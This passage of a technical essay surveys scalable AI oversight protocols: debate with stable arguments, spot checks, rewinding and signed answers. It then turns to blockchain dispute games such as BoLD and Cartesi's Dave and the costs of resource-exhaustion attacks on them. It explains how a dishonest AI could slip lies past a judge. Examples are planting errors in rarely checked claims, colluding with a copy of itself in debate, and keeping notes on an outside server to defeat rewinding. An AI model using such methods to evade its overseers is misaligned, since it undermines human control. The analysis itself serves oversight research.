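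In the example with 66 studies in favor, any set that reverses the majority contains at least 17 of them, so giving each a weight of 1/17 is enough, and the total is 66/17. If the conclusion requires all 99 claims to be true, each claim can reverse it alone and needs a weight of 1, for a total of 99.

A mixed case shows why the weights matter. Suppose the conclusion needs both a majority of the 99 studies and one key experiment. The experiment gets a weight of 1 and each of the 66 studies in favor gets 1/17, so Bob checks the experiment about 20% of the time and each of those studies about 1.2% of the time. The weights now total 4.9, which is over the limit, and Alice would need 74 studies in favor to get back under it.

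Mathematicians call the smallest total the fractional block sensitivity, and they developed it to study how much of an input a computer has to read. *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, 2013) describes a checker testing whether an input is what someone claims. The checker reads each bit with a probability equal to its weight and rejects the claim if any of the bits it reads disagree with it. Bob checks Alice's supporting claims in nearly the same way.

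The measure can also be defined as the most that linked errors can shift the conclusion per unit of error about any part. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) attributes the equality of the two definitions to a standard result about pairs of optimization problems. One definition therefore limits what a lying Bob can do in prover-estimator debate, and an honest Bob can use the other to catch a lying Alice in the newer protocol. A robustness condition for proofs by a single AI is a special case of the same measure.

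Bob can calculate the weights for a majority vote with a simple formula. But a complicated rule with *q* parts may have close to 2^*q* sets to consider, so the work would again grow exponentially. Li and colleagues therefore assume that the debaters agree on a fairly simple rule at the start. The judge must also be able to confirm that the rule is reasonable, for instance that a majority of studies would justify the assumption.

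### Why a lie is caught at least once in ρ^*d* runs

Suppose Alice's answer is false. The proof follows the lie down through the argument:

1. What she says about the supporting claims has to lead to her answer, or she loses immediately. Since the answer is false, she must be wrong about at least one of them.
2. Consider the set of all the claims she is wrong about. Correcting them would give the true answer, so together they reverse the conclusion.
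3. Bob's weights for any such set add up to at least 1, and his weights for all the claims add up to at most ρ. He therefore picks a claim she is wrong about with a probability of at least 1/ρ.
4. If he does, Alice has to defend another false statement one level down, and the same reasoning applies.
5. After *d* levels, the chance that she is still defending a false statement, or has already lost, is at least 1/ρ^*d*. The judge then catches it.

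Bob never learns which claims are false. The proof doesn't limit Alice's intelligence or computation, so Bob doesn't have to match them, as he would in prover-estimator debate. The guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and Bob can use the same strategy against every Alice. An honest Alice wins every run if her argument is stable and she knows the right answers.

Take an argument with three levels, 99 parts at each level and a limit of 4. It has 99³, or 970,299, final claims. If the main claim is false, each run catches the lie with a probability of at least 1/64. The chance that the lie survives *N* runs is at most

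(63/64)^*N*,

which falls below 5% at *N* = 191. The judge checks 191 final claims, or about one in 5,000. Alice has to write out at most 297 supporting claims per run, which comes to 56,727 in all, and Bob does three small calculations per run.

The work required depends only on the argument's shape and the limit on ρ. A dishonest Alice can't increase it by adding clever detail, and a dishonest Bob can't make an honest Alice answer more than 191 times. In that respect, the task determines the honest side's workload, as in doubly-efficient debate, but Alice no longer has to write out the nearly one million final claims.

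The calculation assumes that an honest Alice never loses a run, so that one defeat proves she lied. This is a demanding assumption with human judges. If the judge disagreed with her about 1% of the final claims, she would get through 191 runs without a defeat only 15% of the time. The rules could allow some defeats, but a liar might lose as few as 1.6% of her runs, compared with 1% for an honest Alice. Telling them apart with 95% confidence either way would take more than 4,000 runs.

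### A matching lower bound

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as an oracle can succeed with far fewer questions. This holds even if Bob and the judge, who make up the honest side, work together, see every claim in the argument, choose each question based on the earlier answers, and talk to Alice as much as they like.

If an argument has one level and 66 supporting studies, and Bob and the judge can check only a few, Alice's 17 false claims may be about the studies they are least likely to check. An average group of 17 gets 17/66 of the checks, so some group gets no more than that. If they check *m* studies, their chance of checking any in that group is at most 17*m*/66, or *m*/ρ. With more levels, the false claims can lie in the least-checked parts of the least-checked branches, and the chance shrinks by another factor of ρ with each added level.

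After *m* questions in an argument with *d* levels, then, the chance of accepting a true conclusion and the chance of accepting some false one differ by at most *m*/ρ^*d*. To be right at least 95% of the time in both cases, Bob and the judge need at least

*m* = 0.9ρ^*d*

questions. In the example that is 58, compared with the 191 that the protocol uses. The bound assumes that all the final claims are different, since otherwise one answer could settle many of them.

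Bob's own predictions of what people would say count as questions here, so the bound limits how far any protocol can reduce the honest side's work, not just the judge's. It also applies to doubly-efficient debate, where the judge has to ask only one question but Bob has to go through all 970,299 final claims himself to choose it.

The bound is high for fragile arguments. If every claim in the three-level example had to be true, ρ would be 99, and any protocol of this kind would need at least 873,000 questions, nearly as many as there are final claims. Li and colleagues see two possible ways around this. One is to use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, perhaps by exploiting the limits on what she can compute. The other is to examine the procedure the oracle uses to produce its answers. Mathematicians can do this in some classical proof systems, but nobody can do it with human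 judgment.

### What an honest side loses

Under both protocols, an honest Alice can lose because her argument is fragile. If exactly 50 of the 99 studies are sound, the assumption has majority support, so she is right, but the sampling protocol rejects her argument before anyone checks a study. In prover-estimator debate, Bob could deny the same conclusion with estimates that are off by only two percentage points for each study.

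Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, because people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on many uncertain judgments and would change if one of them were wrong. That seems reasonable for a survey of studies, but much less so for a long mathematical proof, where every step has to be right and usually is. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Barnes wrote that the 2025 definition of stability ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate. The corrected definition lets errors grow, but a proof with 99 necessary steps still has a ρ of 99.

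Raising the limit admits more true arguments but requires more runs. With a limit of 6 instead of 4, Alice could win with 59 studies in favor instead of 66, but three levels would take 646 runs instead of 191.

The number of runs also rises exponentially with depth. With ρ at 4, five levels take about 3,000 runs and ten levels about 3 million. Arguments with many parts at each level take fewer runs, because they need fewer levels to reach the same number of final claims. With 99 parts per level, the number of runs grows roughly as the number of final claims to the power 0.3, so an argument with a million times as many final claims takes about 64 times as many runs. Splitting a computation into halves that must both be right saves nothing, because ρ is then 2, a million steps take 20 levels, and 2^20 is about a million.

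Alice can sometimes make a fragile argument stable by gathering more evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a coder could supply many overlapping tests, so that the code probably works even if any one test is unreliable. They also prove that if every judgment in an argument is supported by enough independent pieces of evidence, a majority vote over the evidence makes the whole argument stable. This adapts a method that John von Neumann used in the 1950s to build reliable machines from unreliable parts.

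The evidence has to be independent, and the protocol has no way to check that. If the judge misreads every piece of evidence for the same reason, the vote will repeat the mistake. Some questions may not have independent evidence. Jacob Pfau of the UK's AI Security Institute suggested testing debaters on whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when the judge can't see the proof. The debaters would have to argue about which proof is more natural, and he found it unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

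Barnes praised the theory in the 2025 paper but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. She thought the hard part was still accepting honest arguments that look obfuscated, and that the protocol didn't solve the examples she and Christiano had given. Irving agreed. Barnes conceded that honest debaters in her physics experiments might have found more stable arguments if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

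She would like a protocol that could determine whether the debaters would know which branch of an argument contained a flaw, if there was one. An honest side could then win with a long, fragile argument that it understood well. Given the lower bound, such a protocol would have to use what the debaters know about the argument, because relying on human judgment alone would take too many questions.

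## Oversight with a single AI and no honest opponent

Every debate protocol so far relies on an honest Bob with enough resources to play his part. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) propose removing him. Alice proves her answer directly to the judge, who rejects anything she can't prove, so a dishonest Alice has no opponent to exhaust.

One objection to debate is that it works only if the two AIs are equally able, have a reason to argue against each other, and include one that tells the truth. Two copies of a dishonest model might instead agree on a false answer.

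The main example is an AI that learns to write long legal contracts. A lawyer could read every passage, but the developer would have to pay for a full review to get one training label. The aim is to let the judge verify the whole contract with only a few human judgments.

### Why ordinary proofs fail with human judgment

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover answers questions from a much weaker verifier. A 1992 theorem shows that one prover is enough for every problem in PSPACE, the same class that the 2018 debate game reaches with two debaters.

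These proofs turn a computation into algebra. For example, "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*, and "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*. The formulas match ordinary logic when *x* and *y* are 0 or 1, but the verifier can also try values like 5 or 17. A single lie would be very hard to find among millions of zeros and ones, but it changes the results for almost all of these other values, so a random check is very likely to expose it.

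Human judgment has no such formula. A judge can ask a person whether a clause is fair, but can't ask what the answer would be at a point partway between two clauses. A proof relativizes if it works with any oracle, including one that nobody can write as a formula, and the proof of the 1992 theorem does not relativize.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, prove that no other method can fill this gap in general. (ROM stands for random oracle model, where the oracle's answers are random.) For some computations that ask the oracle *t* questions, the verifier must ask a number of questions proportional to *t*, however long it talks to the prover. The main idea of the proof is simple:

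1. Take a computation whose result depends on every answer, such as whether the number of yes answers is odd.
2. A dishonest Alice picks one question at random and pretends that its answer is the opposite of the real one. Otherwise she does exactly what an honest prover would do.
3. The judge can notice only by asking that particular question. A judge who asks *m* of the *t* questions has a chance of about *m*/*t*.

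With 10,000 human judgments and 200 questions, the judge would catch the dishonest AI 2% of the time. Barbara and colleagues point out that this trick takes no more computation than an honest proof, so the result holds even if the judge faces only dishonest AIs with limited computing power.

Debate avoids the problem because an honest Bob goes through all 10,000 answers and tells the judge which one is false. Without him, the judge needs some other reason to trust the answers nobody checks.

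### Spot checks

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by requiring the computation to be *ε*-robust, meaning that its result stays the same when up to a share *ε* of the oracle's answers are wrong. This property is closely related to stability. In the survey of 99 studies, a majority of 66 still holds if up to 16 judgments (about 16%) are wrong, but a single wrong judgment can overturn a majority of 50.

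Later questions may depend on earlier answers, so one wrong answer can change everything that follows. Under the definition, this is still a single error, and the final result must hold despite it. A research plan that depends on one early judgment therefore isn't robust, no matter how many judgments come later.

Their most efficient protocol for robust computations has five steps:

1. Alice carries out the whole computation and records every question to the oracle with its answer.
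2. She sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of this record. She can't change any entry later without the judge noticing.
3. She proves that the recorded answers lead to her result. This part involves no human judgment, so an ordinary proof works.
4. The judge picks 2/*ε* entries at random, and Alice reveals them.
5. The judge puts those questions to people, and accepts her result only if every answer matches.

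Suppose reviewing a contract takes 10,000 judgments and the result is robust to 1% of them being wrong. If Alice's result is false, more than 100 of her recorded answers must be wrong. The judge checks 200 entries and misses all the wrong ones with a probability of at most

0.99^200 ≈ 13%.

This falls below 5% with 300 checks and to about 0.2% with 600. The numbers would be the same for a review with ten million judgments.

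An honest Alice passes every time if she knows what people would say. If she mispredicts 1% of their answers, her result is still right, but she passes all 200 checks only 13% of the time. She could ask people all 10,000 questions, but the protocol is meant to avoid that. If the result were robust to 5% errors, the judge could allow up to five mismatches in 200 checks. This honest Alice would then pass 98% of the time and a dishonest one about 6%.

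The fingerprint protects the judge only from an Alice who can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure even if Alice has unlimited computing power, but it takes the judge more work. Alice sends longer checksums instead of the fingerprint, and the judge's reading time grows with the size of the computation. The number of questions people must answer also grows, roughly in proportion to the number of levels at which questions depend on earlier answers.

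### One question for an algebraic oracle

Sometimes a single question is enough, even if the result isn't robust. For this to work, the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial, meaning a formula built from fairly small powers of its inputs.

Two different straight lines meet at most once, and two different polynomials of degree *D* agree at no more than *D* points. Alice encodes all her questions in one polynomial and all the answers in another. She commits to both and proves that these answers lead to her result. The judge then picks a random point, asks Alice for the value of each polynomial there, and asks the oracle whether the second polynomial's value is the right answer to the first's.

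If even one recorded answer is false, the answer polynomial is wrong almost everywhere. The polynomial has degree 100 million and there are 2^128 points to choose from, so Alice's chance of escaping detection is less than one in 10^30.

A standard method turns any database into such a polynomial, so this could help check an AI's answers against a fixed collection of documents. But someone trustworthy has to answer questions at points that don't correspond to any entry in the database. People can't do this for their own judgments, so the method doesn't yet help with contracts. Chen and colleagues see it as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could imitate.

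### Rewinding the AI

Three months later, in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) noted that the July protocols still require much more work from the judge than debate does, and reduced that work by using the judge's control over the computer on which Alice runs.

Once Alice has prepared her record, the judge saves a snapshot of her state. The judge asks for one entry, restores the snapshot, and asks for another. Alice never remembers the earlier requests, so she can't adjust her answers to fit them. This binds her as if she had written the whole record down in advance, so the judge doesn't need a fingerprint of it. Cross-examination uses copies of a debater in much the same way, but here there is no opponent.

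Because this method uses no cryptography, it is secure even if Alice has unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues think this matters more now that researchers are using AI to test cryptographic assumptions. They cite AI-generated results, still under review, that would disprove the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve. If those results are right, they lead to a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, a widely used system. (The July protocols rely on other assumptions.)

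The judge checks (ln 6)/*ε* answers, or 180 for a result that is robust to 1% errors. One run accepts a false result at most a third of the time, including errors in the other parts of the proof. Seven runs take 1,260 checks and reduce this to at most one in 2,187. An honest Alice's work grows only in proportion to the size of the original computation. The judge must read the description of the computation once, but can reuse this preparation for every new input.

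Guan and colleagues tested the method with the image classifier that served as the judge in the 2018 digit experiment. In their computation, the classifier is given many random six-pixel views of a digit, and a majority vote of the classifier's answers decides whether the digit is, for example, a 5. The number of views ranged from 256 to 67 million, but the median number of answers the verifier checked stayed between 74 and 80. The verifier's chance of accepting a false result was less than one in a trillion.

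So few checks were enough because these votes were robust to errors in about 30% of the answers. If they were robust to errors in only 1% of the answers, the same confidence would take about 2,800 checks.

For large computations, producing the proof took Alice about 60 times as long as the computation alone. That ratio is probably higher than it would be in practice, because the computation only looked up stored answers. If every answer required running a large AI model, producing the proof would take much less time relative to the computation.

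The experiment shows that the software works but provides little evidence about real oversight. The researchers chose images with robust votes, and they acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated the majority by sampling a similar number of views itself, without any proof. The protocol becomes useful when later steps depend on the answers, and the researchers haven't tested it on such a task.

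Rewinding also fails if Alice can store information somewhere the judge doesn't restore. An AI agent with internet access could save each request on an outside server and read its notes after every rewind. The judge therefore has to isolate Alice completely or restore everything she can write to.

### Signed answers

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* describes a method that needs neither robustness nor an honest opponent. The oracle digitally signs each answer together with its question. Alice collects the signed answers and proves that she has a complete record in which every signature is valid and the answers lead to her result. The judge can check this proof without asking anyone anything. Alice would have to forge a signature to change any answer.

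The proof can also keep the record private. For example, an AI could use a doctor's signed answers to prove to an employer that an employee is fit to work at heights, without showing the employer any medical records.

The judge has to trust the signer to give genuine answers and keep the signing key secret. Anyone who stole the key could certify as many false answers as they liked.

This method saves little human effort when a person does the signing. If a contract review takes 10,000 judgments, people have to make and sign all 10,000. It makes more sense when many judges can rely on the same signed answers, or when the oracle is a database or a laboratory test. Trusted hardware could also run a model that imitates human judgment and sign its answers, but the signature would prove only what the model answered, not that a person would agree.

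### Where the burden goes

With spot checks or rewinding, a dishonest Alice can't make more work for the judge by telling a more elaborate lie. At 1% robustness, people answer at most 180 questions in one run of the rewinding protocol, however much she spends. As in doubly-efficient debate, this limit applies only to one claim at a time.

An honest Alice still has to prove every true answer, including those nobody doubts, whereas in debate a user can accept her answer when Bob raises no objection. If she lacks the resources to prove a true claim, the judge rejects it. That is usually a safer mistake than accepting a false claim, but not always. Suppose an AI correctly warns that a program has a serious security flaw but can't finish the proof before the program's release. A judge who ignores unproved claims would let the release go ahead.

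Alice also has to carry out the whole computation and can't defend just one branch of it, as she could in a recursive debate.

A more serious problem is that the spot checks don't test whether a result is robust. Suppose a majority of 10,000 judgments decides whether a contract is acceptable, and only 4,950 are favorable. Alice needs just 51 false answers to reverse the result, and 180 checks would miss all of them about 40% of the time. The judge can't know in advance that the vote is this close.

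The judge can fix this case by requiring a margin. If Alice has to show at least 5,101 favorable judgments, she needs at least 101 false answers to get a contract without a majority accepted. But then an honest Alice can't prove that a contract with 5,050 favorable judgments has a majority. The sampling protocol of Li and colleagues has the same drawback, because it rejects arguments that aren't stable enough.

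Chen and colleagues suggest making a task more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This takes more judgments and works only if the mistakes are independent, as with majority votes over evidence in debate. They leave open which real oversight tasks are robust enough.

### The case for keeping debate

The table compares the methods for a computation with 10,000 human judgments. The first two rows assume 1% robustness and a single run.

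| Method | Questions to people | Must the result be robust? | What the judge has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot checks with a fingerprint | 200 | Yes | Alice can't break the cryptography |
| Rewinding | 180 | Yes | Alice has no outside memory |
| Signed answers | 10,000, all before the proof | No | The signer, and that Alice can't break the cryptography |
| Doubly-efficient debate | 1, if people agree on the answers | No | One debater is honest and has enough computation |

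Debate is much better for computations where every step has to be right. If one wrong judgment in 10,000 would reverse the result, an honest Bob can find it, and the judge needs to ask only one question. Without Bob or a signer, the judge would have to check nearly all 10,000 judgments.

Debate can also help when the judge doesn't know how to do the task, because Alice can propose a procedure and Bob can attack it. The single-AI protocols start from a procedure that the judge already has but lacks the resources to carry out. Chen and colleagues list proofs for tasks where the judge has no procedure as an open problem.

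The objection that debate needs a truthful AI is fair, but it leaves out the reason to expect one. Developers reward each debater for exposing the other's mistakes, so a debater can gain by telling the truth even if it doesn't value honesty. If this reward is too weak to stop two copies of a model from cooperating against the judge, debate could fail however much computation Bob has, while a single-AI proof would still work under its assumptions.

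A developer could use both spot checks and debate. Spot checks suit large numbers of similar judgments, none of which matters much on its own. Debate could then handle the few judgments that could each change the result, where an honest opponent is most useful and has much less to check.

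## Blockchain disputes, where exhaustion is the expected attack

The halving version of doubly-efficient debate closely resembles refereed computation, a procedure that Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum described in the early 2010s and that already protects billions of dollars. Two computers run the same long program and disagree about the result. A referee with too little computing power to run the whole program makes them repeatedly halve the disputed part (bisection) until one step remains, then runs that step and rejects the computer that got it wrong.

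On Ethereum, a large blockchain, running a program is expensive because every computer that maintains the ledger repeats the work. An optimistic rollup is a cheaper system that processes transactions elsewhere and posts only claims about the results to Ethereum. A claim takes effect if nobody disputes it within about a week. If somebody does, a program on Ethereum referees the dispute.

Anyone who posts a claim has to put down a bond and loses it if the claim is false. The bond matters because accounts are free, so one attacker can pose as thousands of people who each make a different false claim.

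The three leading optimistic rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, together secured more than $30 billion in February 2025, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025).

### How a correct claim can lose

A correct claim wins every match that somebody properly defends. An attacker can therefore get a false claim accepted only by exhausting the honest side's resources or by stopping its moves from reaching Ethereum. In *BoLD*, Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024) design against resource exhaustion, among other attacks, and conclude that a good system should make an attacker spend far more than the honest side and let honest participants pool their money.

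The attacker also has much more to gain, since a successful false claim might win everything in the rollup, while a defender who stops the theft gets none of that money. Coutinho (2024) argues in *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* that designers should therefore expect the attacker to be much richer. Arbitrum replies that the honest side includes everyone with money on the rollup, who all have a great deal to lose. That is true, but each of them would prefer that somebody else pay for the defense.

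### One match at a time, or all at once

In the original procedure, each claim belonged to one player. An attacker could post the correct result and then lose on purpose by giving wrong answers during the bisection. The referee therefore couldn't treat players with the same claim as a team, and each honest participant had to defend their own claim separately.

Canetti and his coauthors suggested two ways to handle many players. In the first, each round eliminates one dishonest player, so an attacker with a thousand false identities can drag the dispute out for a thousand rounds. In the second, everyone plays all opponents whose claims differ from their own at the same time, so five honest participants facing a thousand false claims would have to play 5,000 matches. If false claims cost almost nothing, an attacker can make the honest side spend without limit.

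Arbitrum's first dispute system, from 2020, let each participant play only one match at a time. Alvarez and colleagues describe how an attacker with many identities could exploit this. One identity posts a false claim, and the others post the correct one. The attacker arranges for the false claim to face these accomplices before any honest participant, and each accomplice loses as slowly as possible. Each identity adds about two weeks, so 25 could delay the result by nearly a year. Arbitrum therefore let only a list of well-known organizations take part.

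### A claim that covers the whole computation

In 2022 Diego Nehab and Augusto Teixeira of Cartesi, a competing rollup project, published a way to stop players from losing on purpose. Arbitrum's researchers independently arrived at a similar idea. Each claim includes a single cryptographic fingerprint covering every intermediate state of the computation and the final state. To make it, a player computes a short code for each state, then keeps combining the codes in pairs until only one remains.

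During the bisection, a player must prove that each answer matches the fingerprint. This binds players to their earlier claims, somewhat as cross-examination binds a debater. A player who has posted the correct history can no longer misrepresent it, so anyone can safely help defend any claim. Honest participants who have never met can act as one team and share a single bond. If one goes offline, another can take the next turn.

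The attacker can still post any number of different false histories, and the honest side has to defeat them. The resources this takes depend on how the system arranges the matches.

### Optimism's disputes

Optimism took a different approach to players who lose on purpose. In Coutinho's 2024 account, its claims cover only the state at one point, but anyone can answer any claim, or add a better answer if someone else has defended a claim badly. Every answer requires a bond. A claim stands if the honest side defeats every challenge to it.

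All the disputes run at once, so the honest side has to protect the correct result while defeating every false one. An attacker can write a program that keeps challenging the correct result and occasionally posts a new false one. The honest side has to answer each move with computing, fees and a bond of its own. Coutinho concludes that an attacker with somewhat more money would win, and thinks the winner could probably take the honest side's bonds as well. He helps develop Cartesi's system, so this is a competitor's assessment.

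### How BoLD prices an attack

BoLD replaced Arbitrum's old dispute system on February 12, 2025. Anyone can now take part, and disputes run in parallel. Each claim has a timer that runs while no rival claim opposes it, and the claim wins when its timer reaches seven days. A dispute adds at most a week to the normal seven-day wait, however many false claims the attacker posts, though more false claims mean more work for the honest side.

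A dispute can cover up to 2^69 steps, far too many to fingerprint one by one, so BoLD has three levels. Players first fingerprint the state after each block of transactions. If they disagree about a block, they fingerprint the state at intervals within it, and then after every step within the disputed interval. They must put down a new bond at each level: 3,600 ether (Ethereum's currency) for the original claim, 555 for the second level and 79 for the third.

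An attacker who posts many false claims at one level can force the honest side to post equally many bonds at the next, without posting any bonds there itself. The honest side is safe only because the bonds shrink from one level to the next. A false claim that costs the attacker 3,600 ether can force the honest side to post 555 ether, a resource ratio of about 6.5. One level down, a false claim that costs the attacker 555 ether can force the honest side to post 79, a ratio of about 7. After allowing for very high transaction fees, Arbitrum puts the overall ratio at 6.46.

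Raising this ratio quickly becomes expensive. If one dispute costs *c* in fees and computing, and the designers want a ratio of *r*, the smallest bond must be about *cr*, the middle one *cr*² and the largest *cr*³. In Coutinho's example, *c* is $1,000, so a ratio of 10 needs a top bond of $1 million, and a ratio of 100 needs one of $1 billion. Few honest participants could afford that, even by pooling their money. Under Arbitrum's own figures, a ratio of 1,000 would require a bond of a million ether, worth $2.56 billion in October 2024.

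### An attack on BoLD

Suppose an attacker has 3 million ether, or about $7.7 billion at that price.

1. The attacker posts 833 different false claims, each with a bond of 3,600 ether.
2. The honest side posts the correct claim with one bond of 3,600 ether.
3. Each false claim leads to a second-level dispute, where the honest side has to put down 555 ether.
4. The honest side therefore needs about 466,000 ether, or $1.2 billion, plus fees.

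Computing is a tiny part of the cost. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* estimates that the heaviest stage of a dispute takes 2.5 hours on a rented computer and costs about $2.50, so 833 of them would cost about $2,100. The honest side could run out of money for bonds long before it ran out for computing.

If the honest side could raise only 300,000 ether, it could fund its part in about 530 of the 833 disputes. The attacker might then win, even though every claim was false. If the honest side raised enough, it would get its bonds back and the attacker would lose all 3 million ether.

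Nehab and colleagues estimate that BoLD was protecting almost twice that amount in 2024, so a successful attack on this scale could have been profitable. It would also have been very risky, because the attacker has to commit the money without knowing how much the honest side can raise, and the honest side includes people with billions of dollars at risk.

Nehab and colleagues say that in BoLD the honest side must spend 13.4% as much as the attacker, and that an attacker with 6.5 times the honest side's money would win. These figures don't agree, because 1/6.46 is 15.5%. The 13.4% is actually 1/(1 + 6.46), the honest side's share of both sides' total spending.

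Their 51% figure for Optimism may also be the honest side's share of total spending by both sides. If so, the honest side would have to spend about 4% more than the attacker, which would fit Coutinho's view that the honest side has no real advantage there.

### Getting the money back

BoLD returns the honest side's bonds after a dispute, but the smaller bonds posted at lower levels take longer to return. When the correct claim wins, the result doesn't show which of those smaller bonds supported it. Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing challenge bonds in Arbitrum BoLD* explains that the lower-level disputes therefore continue after the main result. With three levels, the whole process could take about four weeks. Defenders who stop playing once the correct claim has won may lose bonds they posted to support it.

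The foundation also promises to refund the honest side's transaction fees, but not its computing costs. Like fee shifting in court, these measures help only people who can pay upfront. To make that payment easier, Arbitrum provides a contract that lets strangers fund a bond together. They have about 6.4 days to raise the money for an opposing claim.

Locking up 3,600 ether costs money even when nobody is attacking, because the owner could have earned interest on it. Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing honest party service fees in Arbitrum BoLD* sets out a plan to repay this lost interest, up to 108 ether a year. The foundation also posts claims itself, with money from the organization that governs Arbitrum. Arbitrum therefore doesn't have to rely entirely on volunteers, but one funded participant would not be nearly enough against 833 false claims.

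### Tournaments

Cartesi's 2022 design pairs up all the claims, so false claims also compete with one another, and the loser of each match drops out. The honest side plays one match per round, and each round eliminates about half of the remaining claims. Three million false claims would take 22 rounds to eliminate. Nehab and colleagues estimate that the honest side would need a bond of 1 ether and about 1 ether in fees.

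The drawback is delay. An attacker might be able to block the honest side's transactions, and Ethereum's developers generally assume this could last up to a week. The tournament has to allow for a week of blocking in every round, so 22 rounds take about 22 weeks.

The delay grows much longer if the tournament has several levels, because one match can contain a smaller tournament. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that eight false claims could keep a two-level tournament going for 16 weeks, while BoLD would finish in one or two weeks. They developed BoLD, so this comparison also comes from a competitor, but Coutinho agrees that Cartesi's design is slow.

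Lerner and Futoransky (2025), in *BATTLE for Bitcoin*, adapt a similar tournament to transfers between Bitcoin and other systems. An honest participant who wins a match can use the reward to pay for the next one, so the money needed at the start doesn't grow with the number of challengers. This avoids the main weakness of repayment after the dispute. However, setting up the system for 1,000 operators requires on the order of a million pre-signed transactions.

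### How Dave shortens the tournament

Dave, Cartesi's successor to this design, allows for one week of blocking over the whole dispute instead of one week per round. With the settings that Nehab and colleagues recommend, it works like this:

1. The referee sorts the claims into groups of four, and each claim plays the other three in its group at the same time. A round lasts 18 hours.
2. A claim that fails to win all its matches gets a mark against it but stays in the dispute.
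3. In the next round, the referee groups claims that have similar numbers of marks.
4. A claim with 21 marks drops out, and the last remaining claim wins.

The marks protect an honest side whose transactions the attacker blocks. The attacker has to block those transactions for at least eight hours to make the honest side miss a round. A week contains only 21 eight-hour periods, so Dave treats a claim with 21 marks as false.

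Grouping claims by their marks stops the attacker from sacrificing some identities to protect others. If the attacker could choose the pairings, half of the false claims could lose repeatedly to the other half, which would stay free of marks. The attacker could then do the same with the survivors, and the dispute would take as long as it did in the old tournament.

Dave also needs only one level. After the bisection, a player settles the last step with a validity proof, a short cryptographic proof that a piece of computation is correct. The referee checks this proof instead of running the step, so each step can contain many instructions and the players have far fewer states to fingerprint.

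### An attack on Dave

Nehab and colleagues estimate that a match costs at most 0.05 ether in fees, so the honest side spends up to 0.15 ether per round. They set the bond at 3 ether. The table uses their figures to work out what attacks of different sizes would cost if the attacker didn't block any transactions.

| False claims | Attacker's bonds (ether) | Honest side's fees (ether) | Days to settle |
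|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48 | 4.4 | 22 |
| 256 | 768 | 5.4 | 27 |
| 65,536 | about 197,000 | 6.6 | 33 |
| About 1 million | about 3.1 million | 7.1 | 35 |
| About 4.3 billion | about 12.9 billion | 8.6 | 43 |

The last row would take far more ether than exists. Blocking the honest side for a full week would add 15 days and up to 3 ether in fees.

These delays aren't a proven maximum. Nehab and colleagues used a program to try every option in disputes with up to 4,096 claims, then assumed that the attacker's best strategy there was also best in larger disputes. Their proven limit for a million claims is 312 rounds, or almost eight months. Even then, the honest side would spend only about 47 ether on fees, so the uncertainty matters much more for delay than for exhaustion.

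Nehab and colleagues compare what each design would cost the honest side in an attack worth 3 million ether.

| Design | Bond and expenses (ether) | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cartesi's tournament with one level | 2 | 22 weeks |
| Dave | 10 | 5 weeks |
| BoLD with one level | 4,000 | 1 week |
| BoLD with three levels, as Arbitrum uses it | about 465,000 | 1 week |

The one-level version of BoLD would use validity proofs, as Dave does. That would remove the extra bonds, but the honest side would still have to contest roughly 3,000 false claims at once.

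Dave protects the honest side from exhaustion much better than BoLD does, but its small bonds make delay cheap. Arbitrum estimated in 2024 that an extra week of delay could cost its users $3.27 million, a week's interest on $3.4 billion at 5% a year. If a rollup of that size used Dave, an attacker willing to forfeit 48 ether, or about $123,000, could make everyone wait roughly two extra weeks. That would cost users nearly $7 million by Arbitrum's estimate. With BoLD, one false claim costs the attacker about $9.2 million and delays withdrawals by one week. A rollup's designers may reasonably prefer BoLD if they worry more about deliberate delays than about an attacker with billions of dollars.

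It isn't clear from this literature whether anyone has attempted a large exhaustion attack on a working rollup. The costs above come from proofs, simulations and estimated fees. Even if no one has attempted one, that would be little evidence of how well the older systems resist such attacks, since Arbitrum let only approved organizations take part until 2025.

### Paying to keep moves out of blocks

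An attacker could also pay to stop the honest side from using its money. On Ethereum, a new block appears every 12 seconds, and a different computer chooses which transactions go into each one. Berger and colleagues study an attacker who pays these computers to leave out the honest side's moves.

Let *T* be the number of blocks before the deadline and *N* the number of moves that the honest side has to make. The honest side has a budget *D* and offers *D*/*N* for each move. The attacker can afford to let *N* − 1 moves through, but has to match the offer in all the other blocks. The attacker can therefore force a win exactly when its budget *A* is at least

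(*T* − *N* + 1)*D*/*N*.

A defender in BoLD needs at most about 60 moves, and a week has about 50,000 blocks in which to make them. The attacker has to spend roughly $832 for every dollar in the defender's budget. The defender needs $12 million against an attacker willing to spend $10 billion, about the value of the assets then in Arbitrum.

About 2% of the computers that choose transactions probably follow Ethereum's default rules, which favor transactions with the highest fees. To keep a move out of a block one of these computers builds, the attacker has to fill almost the whole block with other expensive transactions, at about 60 times the defender's cost. This lowers the defender's necessary budget to $5.6 million. If around 20 computers could each put a transaction into a block, the attacker would have to pay all of them, and the defender would need less than $1 million.

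This result is encouraging, but it covers a single dispute, and three of the four researchers work for Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum. Berger and colleagues note that an attacker could open several at once, forcing the defender to make more moves. If ten false claims raised the number of moves from 60 to 600, and each move needed its own block, the defender would need a budget of about $121 million instead of $12 million. The model also leaves out the part of Ethereum's fees that rises automatically when blocks are full.

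### Challengers who don't get paid

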